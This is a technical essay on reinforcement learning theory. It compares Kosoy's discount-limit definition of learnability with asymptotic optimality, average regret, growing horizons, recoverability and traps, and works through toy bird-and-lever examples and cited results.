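If n = 1,000, the prior probabilities are equal, and the agent follows its first draw until 90% of the discount weight has passed, then 999 times in 1,000 it spends all that time pecking a dead lever. The next few draws are almost as likely to be wrong and last just as long, so its expected utility is about 0.001, although the first lever would have given it nearly 1. This is true at every γ because the block lengthens with the horizon. The class is easy to learn in Kosoy's sense, because trying each lever once takes only 1,001 steps. Thompson sampling would learn it too if it drew again after every peck. When it waits a full horizon between draws, it is asymptotically optimal at each γ, but its regret stays close to 1 as γ approaches one.

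### How long a bad start may be

In the discount limit, a bad start has a price. Suppose the agent gets nothing for m steps, and after that does as well as if it had acted optimally all along. The first m steps carry a share 1−γ^m of the weight and rewards never exceed 1, so

Reg ≤ 1 − γ^m.

The bound is exact if the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step to an agent that acts well. For γ near one, γ^m is close to e^(−m(1−γ)), so the loss from the bad start tends to zero exactly when m(1−γ) does. The bad start can therefore grow without limit as γ approaches one and the loss will still tend to zero, provided the bad start becomes a vanishing fraction of the horizon, 1/(1−γ).

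| Length of the bad start | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.99999 | γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Square root of the horizon | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Horizon divided by its natural logarithm | 13.5% | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| A tenth of the horizon | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| The whole horizon | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |

At γ = 0.999, a start lasting a tenth of the horizon loses less utility than a logarithmic one, but its loss does not shrink as γ approaches one. The loss from the logarithmic start tends to zero, but so slowly that it is still 7% of the utility at a horizon of a million steps.

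The calculation assumes that the agent can recover completely. If its first action leads to Hell, m is 1 and the regret is still 1, because the loss continues after the bad start. Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret measured from step 0 includes all the reward that the agent has made unattainable.

The discount limit does not constrain behaviour far beyond the horizon. For example, each bird that tests two levers and then commits to one could be changed so that after (1−γ)^(−2) steps it switches permanently to the lever it judged worse. At γ = 0.99 the switch comes at step 10,000, a hundred horizons in, and the later steps carry only about 2 × 10^−44 of the total discount weight. The changed family still learns the class, but no bird in it is asymptotically optimal, because each one ends up pecking what is almost certainly the worse lever for ever.

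So neither property implies the other. The altered birds learn without being asymptotically optimal, and Thompson sampling with horizon-long blocks is asymptotically optimal at every discount without learning. For an agent built for practical use, the failure that the discount limit allows is much more acceptable if the agent's rewards stop mattering after a few horizons. A designer who cares about step 10,000 can choose a γ that gives that step some weight.

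### When the discounted and average limits agree

The discount limit is much closer to the ordinary theory of average regret, provided that one policy is in use at every γ. Suppose also that the environment has one benchmark policy that is optimal for every γ above some threshold. Such a policy is Blackwell-optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell, who proved that every finite MDP has one. Let d_t be the benchmark's expected reward at step t minus the agent's. Then the regret above the threshold is (1−γ) Σ γ^t d_t, and the average regret over T steps is

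A_T = (d_0 + d_1 + … + d_(T−1)) / T.

With rewards between 0 and 1, *the regret tends to zero as γ approaches one exactly when A_T tends to zero as T grows.*

The step from averages to discounts goes back to Abel's work on power series. Replacing each d_t by the difference between two successive totals and collecting terms gives

(1−γ) Σ γ^t d_t = Σ w_T A_T, where w_T = (1−γ)² T γ^(T−1) and T runs from 1 to infinity.

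The weights w_T sum to one, so discounted regret is a weighted average of the average regrets A_T over all run lengths T. The weights are largest when T is about one effective horizon. Runs of ten steps or fewer have a combined weight of only 0.5% at γ = 0.99 and 0.005% at γ = 0.999. If A_T is small for every T beyond some point, discounted regret therefore also becomes small as γ approaches one, because the weight on shorter runs vanishes. The same identity implies that when total regret is c√T, discounted regret is about 0.89c√(1−γ).

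Hardy and Littlewood proved the converse in 1914 for bounded rewards. It can fail without a bound, for example when d_t is 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on. The discounted sum is then (1−γ)/(1+γ)², which tends to zero as γ approaches one, but A_T keeps alternating between values near 1/2 and −1/2.

Karamata's later proof shows why this cannot happen when rewards are bounded. If the discounted regret vanishes as γ approaches one, it also vanishes with γ², γ³ and every higher power in place of γ. Adding suitable multiples of these discounted sums produces other weightings of the steps, including one that gives nearly equal weight to each step up to T and almost none to later steps. Because d_t is bounded, the sum under this weighting differs only slightly from the ordinary average over T steps.

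For finite MDPs, the theorem connects Kosoy's definition with the usual one. The best plan for exactly T steps beats a Blackwell-optimal policy by at most a constant, so average regret against either is the same in the limit. A single policy therefore learns a class of finite MDPs in Kosoy's sense exactly when it has sublinear regret in every MDP in the class. The theorem doesn't extend to policies tuned to γ. Each test-and-commit bird, run for ever, has a fixed chance of having picked the wrong lever, so its total regret grows linearly even though the family of birds learns.

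Regret also depends on the benchmark. Suppose the bird's first move commits it permanently to a feeder or a granary. The feeder gives 0.3 seeds per step on average. In the granary the bird can wait for any number of steps n, then eat one seed per step for n steps, and then gets nothing more. With a discount the granary is worth γ^n − γ^(2n), which is at most 1/4, so the feeder is optimal at every γ and choosing it has zero regret. But over exactly T steps, the bird could wait in the granary for half the time and eat for the other half, averaging 0.5 seeds per step. Compared with that plan, the bird at the feeder has total regret of about 0.2T.

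The granary example is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem compares the agent with one fixed policy and the granary plan changes with T. Discounted and undiscounted regret give different results here because they compare the agent with different policies. The example needs infinitely many states to track the store, so the problem doesn't arise in finite MDPs.

### Horizons that grow with age

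An agent could also look further ahead as it gets older. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* allows any weights γ_1 ≥ γ_2 ≥ … with a finite sum. At age k, the agent's discounted value is the weighted average of its rewards from step k on, with the weights rescaled to sum to one. Hutter keeps the weights fixed and lets k go to infinity, so the limit is in age, not in the discount.

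The main theorem holds for any such weights and any bounded sequence of rewards. If the average reward over the first m steps converges as m grows, and the discounted value converges as k grows, then the two limits are equal. Whether the existence of one limit guarantees the existence of the other depends on how fast the horizon grows.

| Weight of step k | Steps that carry half the remaining weight at age k | What follows |
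|---|---|---|
| γ^k | a constant | if the discounted limit exists, so does the average |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | k | each exists exactly when the other does |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | if the average limit exists, so does the discounted one |

With geometric discounting, the average reward can converge even when the discounted value doesn't. Suppose rewards come in alternating blocks of ones and zeros, with lengths 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. The average tends to 1/2. But for any fixed γ, the blocks eventually become much longer than the horizon, so the agent's discounted value keeps swinging between nearly 1 and nearly 0.

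If the horizon at step k grows like k², the average reward can oscillate while the discounted value converges. Suppose blocks of reward 0 alternate with blocks of reward 1, and each block is twice as long as the one before. The average then oscillates forever between 1/3 and 2/3, because each block, when it ends, makes up about half of the time so far. An agent that looks ahead k² steps sees so many future blocks that its discounted value tends to 1/2.

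Kosoy's limit takes the geometrically discounted reward from step 0 and lets γ approach one. Theorems of Abel and of Hardy and Littlewood show that this limit exists exactly when the limit of the average reward does. It is 1/2 for the slowly growing blocks and doesn't exist for the doubling ones. In this respect, letting γ approach one resembles Hutter's intermediate case, where the horizon grows in proportion to age.

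Hutter finds that case attractive. Nobody has to choose a lifespan or a value of γ in advance, the agent doesn't abandon its own plans as it ages, and people of age k perhaps seldom plan further ahead than the next k years. He is wary of letting γ approach one, because the limiting policy can be very bad. The following example is adapted from his example of an agent that gains by waiting. A bird gets nothing until it first presses a button, and if it first presses at step k, it gets (k−1)/k at every step from then on. The best k is roughly the square root of the horizon. At γ = 0.9999 that is about 100 steps, which gives a utility of 0.98. As γ approaches one, the best k grows without limit, so the optimal policies converge to one that waits for ever and gets nothing.

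Kosoy's definition avoids this problem because it takes the limit of the regrets and never uses the limiting policy. Hutter also objects that one still has to pick a γ below one and has no rule for doing so. This objection applies to Kosoy's definition as much as to others.

A growing horizon doesn't recover the utility lost in a bad start, either. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), the first m steps carry a share m/(m+1) of the total, so half the weight is on the very first step and 99% is on the first 99. The agent is therefore extremely short-sighted when judged from the first step, and becomes far-sighted only when judged from later steps, ignoring everything that happened before them.

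For these same weights, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Their counterexample is a lever that gives a large reward only after the bird has pecked it for as many steps in a row as the bird's age when it began. Each test takes up half of the bird's life so far, so repeating it forever permanently lowers the bird's average reward, while a bird that stops testing misses the large reward. The slow lever that takes half an effective horizon to start giving rewards causes the same problem as γ approaches one, because in both cases the necessary test remains a fixed share of the time that counts.

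### Recoverable mistakes

Asymptotic optimality does lead to low regret in recoverable environments, where every mistake can eventually be repaired with little loss of value. The definition considers an arbitrary policy that controls the first t−1 steps before the optimal policy takes over. It compares the expected value from step t onward with what that value would have been had the optimal policy acted from the beginning. The environment is recoverable if the gap tends to zero as t grows, even for the worst choice of early policy.

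Leike and colleagues proved that a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in any recoverable environment if the discount weights are all positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than elapsed time. At late steps, asymptotic optimality makes the policy's value close to the best attainable from its current position. Recoverability makes that best value close to the best attainable from where the optimal policy would have been. So there is a step t₀ such that the policy's discounted shortfall against any competitor, counted from t₀ or any later step, is below a small number ε.

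A lemma adapted from Hutter's work then turns discounted shortfalls into a plain sum. Over m steps, total regret is at most

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + (1+ε)/(1−ε) · H_m(ε),

where H_m(ε) is the number of steps after step m that carry all but a share ε of the remaining weight. The agent may lose everything before t₀, and about ε per step after it. The last term covers an agent that is giving up reward near step m for gains that arrive only after the count has stopped. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 1,000, the horizon term is about 468, and the bound over a million steps is about 11,500, or 1.15% of the maximum reward. Dividing by m and letting it grow leaves ε, which can be as small as one likes.

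Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. In the earlier example, a bird earns 0.5 per step in one tree and 0.8 in another, and flying between them takes one step. At γ = 0.99, the best value for a bird in the worse tree is 0.789, compared with 0.8 for a bird already in the better one. This gap of 0.011 is the same at step 10 and at step 10 million. Because it doesn't tend to zero, this harmless environment isn't recoverable. An environment with two ordinary levers is recoverable, because pecking the wrong lever doesn't change the odds.

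The theorem covers far more environments when the horizon grows, provided it grows more slowly than the agent's age. Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^(−√t)/√t, for which the horizon grows roughly like √t. At step 10,000, 99% of the remaining weight falls within about the next 940 steps, and at step 1,000,000 within about the next 9,200. A one-step flight therefore matters less and less relative to the horizon. With any growing horizon, every finite POMDP whose states remain reachable from one another is recoverable. Letting γ approach one has a similar effect, but for each γ the agent's horizon stays the same as it ages. At γ = 0.999, the gap between the two trees shrinks to 0.0011.

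Low regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality, even in a choice between two levers. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. A bird that pecks the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has total regret that grows only like log T. But at each of those steps its value is at least 1−γ below the best possible, so for a fixed γ the gap does not converge to zero.

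Without recoverability, even a policy that is optimal for its discount can have linear regret, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also notes. Suppose the bird's first move commits it to either 0.6 seeds per step forever or a feeder that gives 1 seed per step for five steps and 0.4 after that. At γ = 0.9 the feeder is worth 0.646, compared with 0.6 for the first option, so the optimal bird takes it and, after five steps, gets 0.2 seeds per step less than the first option would have given. At γ = 0.99 the feeder is worth only 0.429, and the optimal bird turns it down.

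## What the limit says about an agent with one fixed horizon

An agent with a fixed discount of, say, γ = 0.999999 has an effective horizon of a million steps. Kosoy's definition concerns how regret behaves as γ approaches one, so taken literally it implies nothing about this agent.

Suppose a family of policies learns a class, and we replace every policy whose effective horizon is below 10^100 steps with a terrible one, such as the policy of a bird that always returns to the lever that has given less reward. The new family still learns the class, because the limit depends only on values of γ arbitrarily close to one. A machine that had taken a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have taken about 4 × 10^26 steps by now, so the policy of every agent anyone could build is among those we replaced.

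We also can't infer from unlearnability that an agent with a fixed γ will have high regret. Suppose every reward is 1/2 until step 10^100, after which the agent is in Heaven or Hell depending on its first move. This environment and its mirror image form an unlearnable pair, for the same reason as the original Heaven and Hell. But an agent with a horizon of a million steps gives almost no weight to anything after step 10^100, so it has almost no regret whatever it does.

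Good results at a fixed horizon don't show that a policy does well in the limit either. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) gives an example with two states. The process starts in state 1, leaves it with probability p per step, and returns with a smaller probability p′. One policy earns its rewards in state 1 and the other in state 2. With p = 0.0009 and p′ = 0.0001, the first policy has the higher expected total reward for about the first 1,900 steps, but in the long run it earns an average of 0.1 per step while the second earns 0.9. Making both probabilities smaller can delay the crossover by any number of steps.

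### No common threshold

For some learnable classes, no family can do well at every horizon beyond some reasonable length, so the problem is not limited to artificial families like the spoiled one.

Suppose a feeder has ten keys, numbered 0 to 9, and opens for good when the last k pecks match its code. Once open, it drops a seed at every step. The class contains a feeder for every code of every length. A bird that knows the code opens the feeder in k pecks, but one that doesn't sees no seeds until it happens to peck the right sequence. Each peck tests at most one new k-digit code, so the bird may learn nothing useful for about 10^k steps.

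A single policy learns this class. For each k, some string of 10^k + k − 1 digits contains every k-digit code. The bird can peck the string for k = 1, then the string for k = 2, and so on, which opens any k-digit lock within 1.12 × 10^k pecks. Its regret on a k-digit lock is therefore at most 1.12 × 10^k × (1−γ), which tends to zero as γ approaches one.

Now fix γ and write h for the effective horizon. Whatever the bird's policy, by step t it has tested at most t + 1 of the 10^k codes. Its utility, averaged over all k-digit codes, is therefore at most

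(1−γ) Σ γ^t (t+1)/10^k = h/10^k.

With a horizon of a million steps and eight-digit codes, that is 0.01, while a bird that knows the code gets almost 1. So every policy has a regret of about 0.99 on some eight-digit code. The same happens at any other γ if the code is long enough.

To keep regret below 0.1 on every four-digit lock, any policy needs a horizon of at least about 9,000 steps, and the bird with the strings needs about 106,000. For twelve digits, both figures are about a hundred million times as large. As with the slow levers, the required horizon grows without limit, in this case as digits are added.

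If no code has more than six digits, however, a single regret bound of roughly 1.1 million × (1−γ) covers the whole class. At a horizon of a billion steps, this bound is about 0.001. To get a numerical bound, a designer therefore has to assume a limit on how complicated the world can be.

### What a rate and its constants add

The case for the definition is that Reg(π_γ, μ, γ) measures the shortfall in the agent's entire expected utility, counted from its first step, at its actual horizon. If this regret is proven to be at most 3√(1−γ) for every environment in a class, a designer whose agent has γ = 0.999999 can calculate that its regret is at most 0.003. The bound therefore gives a guarantee for one agent with one horizon, about the same quantity that the definition requires to vanish in the limit. Kosoy's work on delegative reinforcement learning contains a theorem of this type.

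Adding a rate to asymptotic optimality achieves less. Suppose that at step t the agent's value is within 1/√t of the best value attainable from wherever it is. At step 10,000 the gap is then at most 0.01, but the agent may be in Hell. No rate of this kind bounds the utility of the agent's whole life unless we also assume that mistakes are recoverable.

A rate alone is not enough, because its constant can be very large. On the locks, regret falls in proportion to 1−γ, but for a twelve-digit code the constant is about 1.1 × 10^12. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees come with no rate. They would prefer finite guarantees, but think these are likely impossible in so general a setting without further assumptions. The locks support this view, since even such an orderly class has no uniform bound.

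One could also give up on limits. The critic in the comments on Kosoy's agenda proposed something closer to AIXI, with a fixed prior. This rules out policies that have been made worse below some horizon, because the policy must be the best available under the prior at each γ separately. But the best available policy can still have enormous regret, as any bird facing a long code does. Kosoy replied that an agent's success in our world shouldn't be just a coincidence. She finds it easier to explain why evolution produced general intelligence if intelligence works in most environments, rather than only on average over a broad collection of them. The critic answered that evolution tries many priors, so it is unsurprising that one of them suits this world. That seems right about evolution, but it is less help to a designer who has to choose a prior once and wants to know beforehand what happens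 if the choice is poor.

### The comparison with time complexity

Kosoy thinks the study of learning agents has to move from the limit to a fixed γ. In the same exchange she compares this to time complexity, where theorists usually start with how an algorithm's running time grows but in the end care about inputs of particular finite sizes.

The comparison makes the spoiled family a much weaker objection. A program that sorts n items in time proportional to n log n could spend an extra century on every list shorter than 10^100 items without changing its asymptotic running time. The theory of sorting is still useful because programmers don't write such programs, and the ones they do write tend to have modest constant factors.

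But n log n is a rate, and learnability alone doesn't specify one. Learnability is closer to computability, which means that some program finishes on every input, however long it takes. A regret bound is the proper counterpart of a running time. Kosoy pairs the two elsewhere in the discussion, when she speaks of time complexity "up to a polynomial" and regret bounds "up to logarithmic factors". On this reading, learnability is a preliminary test of whether a problem can be solved at all.

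The sorting bound is also more uniform, because one constant covers every list of n items, while the lock bound has a different constant for each code length. The lock bound is like a running time of 10^k × n, where k measures some awkward feature of the input. Computer scientists study such running times and find them useful when k is small.

The analogy is weakest on measurement. A programmer who doubts the constants can run the program and time it, but measuring regret requires knowing the best achievable utility, and hence the environment. That is possible in a simulation, but Kosoy wants guarantees for cases such as the spaceship, where no simulation is faithful enough, so the constants have to come from a proof. The analogy therefore supports studying the limit first, as she does, but researchers can't rely on experiments for the finite stage as programmers often do. She eventually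 wants a quantitative theory of risk assessment, and a limit alone doesn't provide the numbers for one.

### From discounted regret to losses over T steps

A designer may prefer to know how much the agent loses over its first T steps, all counted equally. A direct calculation helps with this at a fixed γ, but the theorem that equates the discounted and average limits doesn't.

Let R be the normalised regret at γ, and let T = 1/(1−γ). In a bandit, the best lever is best at every step, so the expected loss d_t at step t is never negative. Ignoring all losses after the first T steps, and giving each of the others the smallest weight that any of them has, can only lower the total:

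R = (1−γ) Σ γ^t d_t ≥ (1−γ) γ^(T−1) (d_0 + … + d_(T−1)).

Since 1−γ is 1/T, the right-hand side is γ^(T−1) times the average loss. The factor γ^(T−1) is always above 1/e, so

average regret over T steps ≤ e·R, with e ≈ 2.72.

The effective horizon is the natural length to choose because the factor is larger at other lengths. The factor rises to about 3.7 over twice as many steps, about 30 over five times as many, and about 11 over a tenth as many.

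The bound overstates the loss unless most of the losses come at the end of the period. For example, when the bird tests each of two levers 100 times at γ = 0.9999 and their means differ by 0.2, its discounted regret is at most 0.0057. The conversion turns this into a bound of 154 seeds lost in 10,000 steps. Counting directly, the bird loses 20 seeds during the test and, on average, at most 37 more from the risk of choosing the wrong lever.

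In an MDP, d_t can be negative. A bird that stays in the worse tree is briefly ahead of one that is in the air on its way to the better tree. The remedy is to charge each action for its long-run effect. Let g be the best long-run average reward, and let b(s) be the bias of state s, the long-run total advantage or disadvantage of starting there. In a communicating finite MDP, where the agent can get from any state to any other, g is the same everywhere and

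g + b(s) = r(s) + max over a of Σ p(s′|s, a) b(s′).

Call the amount by which an action falls short of this maximum its waste. Waste is never negative, so it can take the place of d_t. Let B be the bias span, the largest difference between two values of b. Adding up the equation along the agent's path, the biases of successive states cancel except at the two ends. Over T steps, the agent's regret is therefore at most its total waste plus B. With discounting the same cancellation happens up to a factor: the discounted waste is at most R + B/T. Applying the bandit argument to the waste gives

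average regret over T steps ≤ e·R + (1+e)·B/T.

For the two trees, B is 1.1, so the extra term is 0.041 at a horizon of 100 steps and 0.0004 at 10,000. This term covers, among other things, the case where a bird sets off for the better tree just before the count stops at step T. This can happen because a discounting agent still looks a full horizon ahead at that step.

*Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) notes the standard result that, with rewards between 0 and 1, B is at most the diameter of the MDP. The diameter is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. A diameter of 50 therefore gives B ≤ 50. With a diameter of a million, the extra term can exceed 1 at a horizon of a million, which makes the bound vacuous.

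The conversion is simpler for an agent that never changes its behaviour. In *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, Boone (2023) proves that if a policy depends only on the present state, its average reward over T steps differs from its long-run average by at most its bias span divided by T. Its normalised discounted reward differs from the same long-run average by at most its bias span multiplied by 1−γ. Neither bound includes the factor e, which allows for an agent whose losses change as it learns.

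With infinitely many states, the conversion can fail altogether. The bird that chose the feeder over the granary has zero discounted regret at every γ, yet it falls short of the best T-step plan by about 0.2 per step at every T. Flynn's *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (1974) gives an example of a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to one but not for average reward.

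### A known environment that still needs tuning

All of this concerns one policy at one γ, and the family may contain a different policy for each γ. The dependence on γ matters even in a known environment, where the agent has nothing to explore. For example, the bird with the button earns nothing until it presses at some step n, and earns 1 − 1/n per step from then on.

Pressing at step n gives a utility of γ^n (1 − 1/n), which is at least 1 − n(1−γ) − 1/n. Waiting longer raises the loss n(1−γ) and lowers the loss 1/n. The two losses are roughly equal when n is near (1−γ)^(−1/2), and regret is then at most 2√(1−γ). This bound goes to zero as γ approaches one, so a family that presses at that step learns the environment.

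No single policy does. Whatever the bird's policy, it presses at step n with some probability q_n, and at every γ its utility is at most Σ q_n (1 − 1/n). That sum is a fixed number below 1, while the best achievable utility tends to 1. Randomising doesn't help, and neither does patience, as the regret at different horizons shows:

| When the bird presses | Horizon 100 | Horizon 10,000 | Horizon 1,000,000 | Horizon 100,000,000 | Limit |
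|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| Step 1,000 | 0.814 | 0.076 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |
| Step 100,000 | 0.814 | 0.980 | 0.093 | 0.0008 | 0.00001 |
| Square root of the horizon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kosoy first defined learnability in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where she notes that sublinear regret may be impossible even in a single known environment, but a class with one member is always learnable. In the comments on her agenda, a critic later objected that excluding irreversible mistakes would exclude every world that obeys the second law of thermodynamics. Kosoy answered that her definition excludes no individual environment, and suspected that the critic had in mind a policy that must work at every horizon.

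Tuning is necessary because the press is final. IISc's lecture slides *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs* contain both the button and a reversible variant. In the variant, a bird at level i can collect 1 − 1/i per step for as long as it likes, or give up one step's reward to climb to level i + 1. If it stays i steps at each level before climbing, its average reward tends to 1. It spends i + 1 steps on each level and loses two seeds there, one from the imperfect reward and one from the climb. Its total regret after T steps is therefore only about 2.8√T, and the same policy suffices for every horizon.

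In a known finite MDP, tuning to the horizon can still help, but only a little. Suppose the bird chooses once between 0.5 seeds per step forever and a feeder that gives 1 seed at the first step and 0.4999 at every later step. The steady 0.5 is Blackwell-optimal, but the feeder is better at any horizon below about 5,000 steps. Boone proves an upper bound on the discount beyond which every optimal policy also has the best long-run average reward, and uses an example like this to show that the bound is tight. A bird that always takes the steady 0.5, whatever its horizon, loses at most half a seed in total. Similarly, in a communicating finite MDP, a Blackwell-optimal policy has normalised regret of at most B(1−γ) at every γ.

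### When the designer doesn't know the horizon

What γ stands for determines how much the dependence on γ matters to a designer. If γ expresses how much the designer cares about later rewards, the designer can choose it. But 1−γ may instead be the chance that the run ends at any given step. Then 1/(1−γ) is the expected length of the run, a fact about the world that the designer may not know. A bird that expects a million steps but gets only a hundred will almost certainly never press the button.

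*What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) calls an algorithm anytime if it doesn't need to know the horizon in advance. The usual way to make an algorithm anytime is the doubling trick, which *Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (2025) also uses. The agent divides time into intervals of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. At the start of each interval, it forgets what it has learned and runs the policy designed for a horizon of that length.

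Suppose the policy for T steps loses at most C√T. The bounds on the losses over successive intervals then form a geometric series, dominated by its last few terms, so the total loss at any time T is at most about 3.4·C√T. In a bandit, combining this with the conversion from discounted regret shows that if a family has normalised regret of at most C√(1−γ), the restarting agent has total regret of at most about 9.3·C√T, without being told T.

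Restarting fixes the strategy of the birds that test two levers and then commit to one. The bird tests again in every interval, for longer each time, so its risk of keeping the worse lever shrinks towards zero. The test must also take up a shrinking share of the interval. Leike warns in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an agent whose horizon grows in proportion to its age may keep spending a constant fraction of that horizon on exploration. Intervals that double in length also grow in proportion to the bird's age, but a bird that tests each lever √L times in an interval of L steps spends only 2/√L of the interval on testing.

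Smaller regret bounds are harder to preserve. If the policy for T steps has regret of at most C log T, the agent can incur logarithmic regret in each of about log₂ T intervals, so the total can grow like (log T)². Besson and Kaufmann prove that no geometrically growing sequence of intervals can preserve a log T bound. Intervals of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 steps and so on, each the square of the one before, do preserve it, up to a factor of at most 4. They come close to preserving √T bounds but fail, because a run may stop early in an interval whose policy is designed for a far longer run.

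In a communicating MDP, the agent may begin an interval in a bad state. If its regret bound holds from every starting state, each restart adds at most about B to the total regret. The first million steps contain about 20 intervals, so restarts add at most about 20B seeds of regret, which is negligible when B is small.

The bird with the button cannot try again. Under the policies for the first few intervals, it would press within a few steps and then earn perhaps half a seed per step forever, whatever the policies for later intervals were. When a choice is final and its best timing depends on the horizon, the designer has to estimate the horizon from outside knowledge. The estimate can be rough. If the true horizon is a million steps, a bird whose estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction loses only about 0.0015.

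## Traps and slow recoveries as the discount approaches one

A bird that presses its button a little too early loses almost nothing, while a bird whose first move leads to Hell loses everything. Letting γ approach one turns this difference of degree into a sharp division between mistakes that still cause a fixed loss in the limit and mistakes that cause none.

### The cost of a single mistake

In a finite MDP, let V(s, γ) be the best normalised value attainable from state s, and let Q(s, a, γ) be the best value attainable after taking action a there. The cost of the action is the difference between them. For γ close enough to one, this cost is a power series in 1−γ:

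V(s, γ) − Q(s, a, γ) = c₀ + c₁(1−γ) + c₂(1−γ)² + …

The action is a trap if c₀ is positive. Equivalently, Kosoy defines the safe actions in a state as those that maximise the limit of Q as γ approaches one. If c₀ is zero, the loss from taking the action shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ. Kosoy bounds this loss by roughly (1−γ)·t, where t is the fastest rate at which any state's value changes with the discount between γ and one.

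Suppose a healthy bird earns 1 per step, and a sick bird earns nothing until it recovers, which happens with probability p at each step. The chance that it is still sick after t steps is (1−p)^t, so falling ill costs

(1−γ) Σ γ^t (1−p)^t = (1−γ)/(1−γ(1−p)).

If p is zero, the loss is 1 at every γ, and the illness is a trap. If p is positive, however small, the loss tends to zero as γ approaches one. But when p and 1−γ are both one in a million, the loss is about one half. If m = 1/p is the average length of the illness and h is the effective horizon, the loss is m/(m + h − 1), which depends almost entirely on the ratio of m to h.

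| Average length of the illness | Horizon 1,000 | Horizon 1 million | Horizon 1 billion | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 1 million steps | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 billion steps | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0 |
| For ever | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here Kosoy's t equals m, so her bound is m/h, which is accurate for short illnesses but uninformative for an illness that lasts a whole horizon.

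Taking the limit also makes any action that causes a permanent loss a trap, however small the loss. An action that kills the bird with probability one in a billion has c₀ = 10^−9, so it is a trap, but an illness that lasts a billion steps is not. At a horizon of a million steps, the action reduces the bird's value by a billionth, while the illness reduces it by 99.9%.

Kosoy acknowledged the problem in the comments on her 2018 agenda, writing that the concept of a trap becomes "fuzzy" at a fixed discount, where a trap is an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value. Someone has to decide what fraction is substantial. If a designer chooses 10%, an agent with a horizon of a million steps should treat an illness as a trap once it lasts about 111,000 steps on average. With a horizon of a billion steps, that threshold rises to about 111 million steps.

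### When the end is unavoidable

Kosoy's remark was part of her answer to the critic who had raised the second law of thermodynamics. The critic asked what "trap" means if no system can return from high entropy to low. Kosoy replied that every state has at least one safe action, because some action must always maximise the limit of Q. If the environment contains a state that the agent can neither escape nor avoid, as the heat death of the universe might be, nothing is a trap.

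To see why, suppose Heaven and Hell are in a world that ends with probability p = 10^−10 at each step, whatever the agent does, and yields no reward afterwards. Heaven is then worth (1−γ)/(1−γ(1−p)), the same expression as for the illness. This tends to zero as γ approaches one, because an agent that looks far enough ahead gives nearly all its weight to the time after the end. Hell is also worth zero, so the wrong first move is no longer a trap, and every family of policies learns the pair, including one that always chooses Hell. Yet at a horizon of a million steps, the first move still determines 99.99% of the attainable value.

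The limit is therefore a good guide only when the horizon is much longer than the recoveries that matter and much shorter than the time to any unavoidable end. If some recoveries take as long as the world lasts, there may be no such horizon.

### How long a horizon long-run optimality needs

An agent with a fixed γ may also do better by entering a trap. In an earlier example, a bird chose between 0.6 seeds per step forever and a feeder that gave 1 seed per step for five steps and 0.4 from then on. The feeder is a trap because it gives 0.2 fewer seeds per step in the long run, but it is the better choice whenever γ is below about 0.922. A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ above some threshold, avoids the feeder. In practice, it matters how high such thresholds can be.

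*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) gives a simple case. A bird can earn 0.01 per step by staying where it is, or walk H steps without food to an orchard where it earns 1 per step. Staying is better exactly when 0.01 > γ^H. The bird therefore walks to an orchard 1,000 steps away only if its effective horizon is at least about 218 steps, and to one a million steps away only if it is at least about 217,000. Denis calls a discount myopic if it is below the threshold at which walking becomes better. A designer who knows the distance and both rewards can calculate a discount that isn't myopic. Knowing only two of these three quantities is not enough, because for every γ there is an MDP that matches the two known quantities but in which the optimal policy at γ does worse in the long run than another policy.

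An agent that is only nearly optimal can still behave wrongly when its discount is above the threshold. Denis ran delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that finds a policy within a chosen error of the optimum with high probability, on a small problem of this type. With γ above the threshold by less than 10^−10, all five runs took about 26 billion steps and ended with the bird staying by the small reward. With γ slightly higher, at 0.85, all five runs found the better policy. Regret measures the shortfall at the agent's own discount, and the two policies have almost the same value when γ is close to the threshold. The first five runs therefore had almost no regret, even though they missed the long-run optimum.

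Every finite MDP has a discount above which all optimal policies are Blackwell-optimal, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) show in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies either coincide everywhere or cross finitely many times. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that depend only on the present state, so the last crossing lies below one.

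Finding the discount from which one Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal isn't enough, because another policy may tie with it at a higher discount. In an example from the same paper, three options have total discounted rewards of 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first is optimal from γ = 1/2 on, but the third also reaches 1 at γ = 3/4, so an agent with exactly that discount could choose it. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the best policy can switch between two options any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. A designer who finds the same best policy at γ = 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 therefore can't conclude that it will stay the best as γ rises further.

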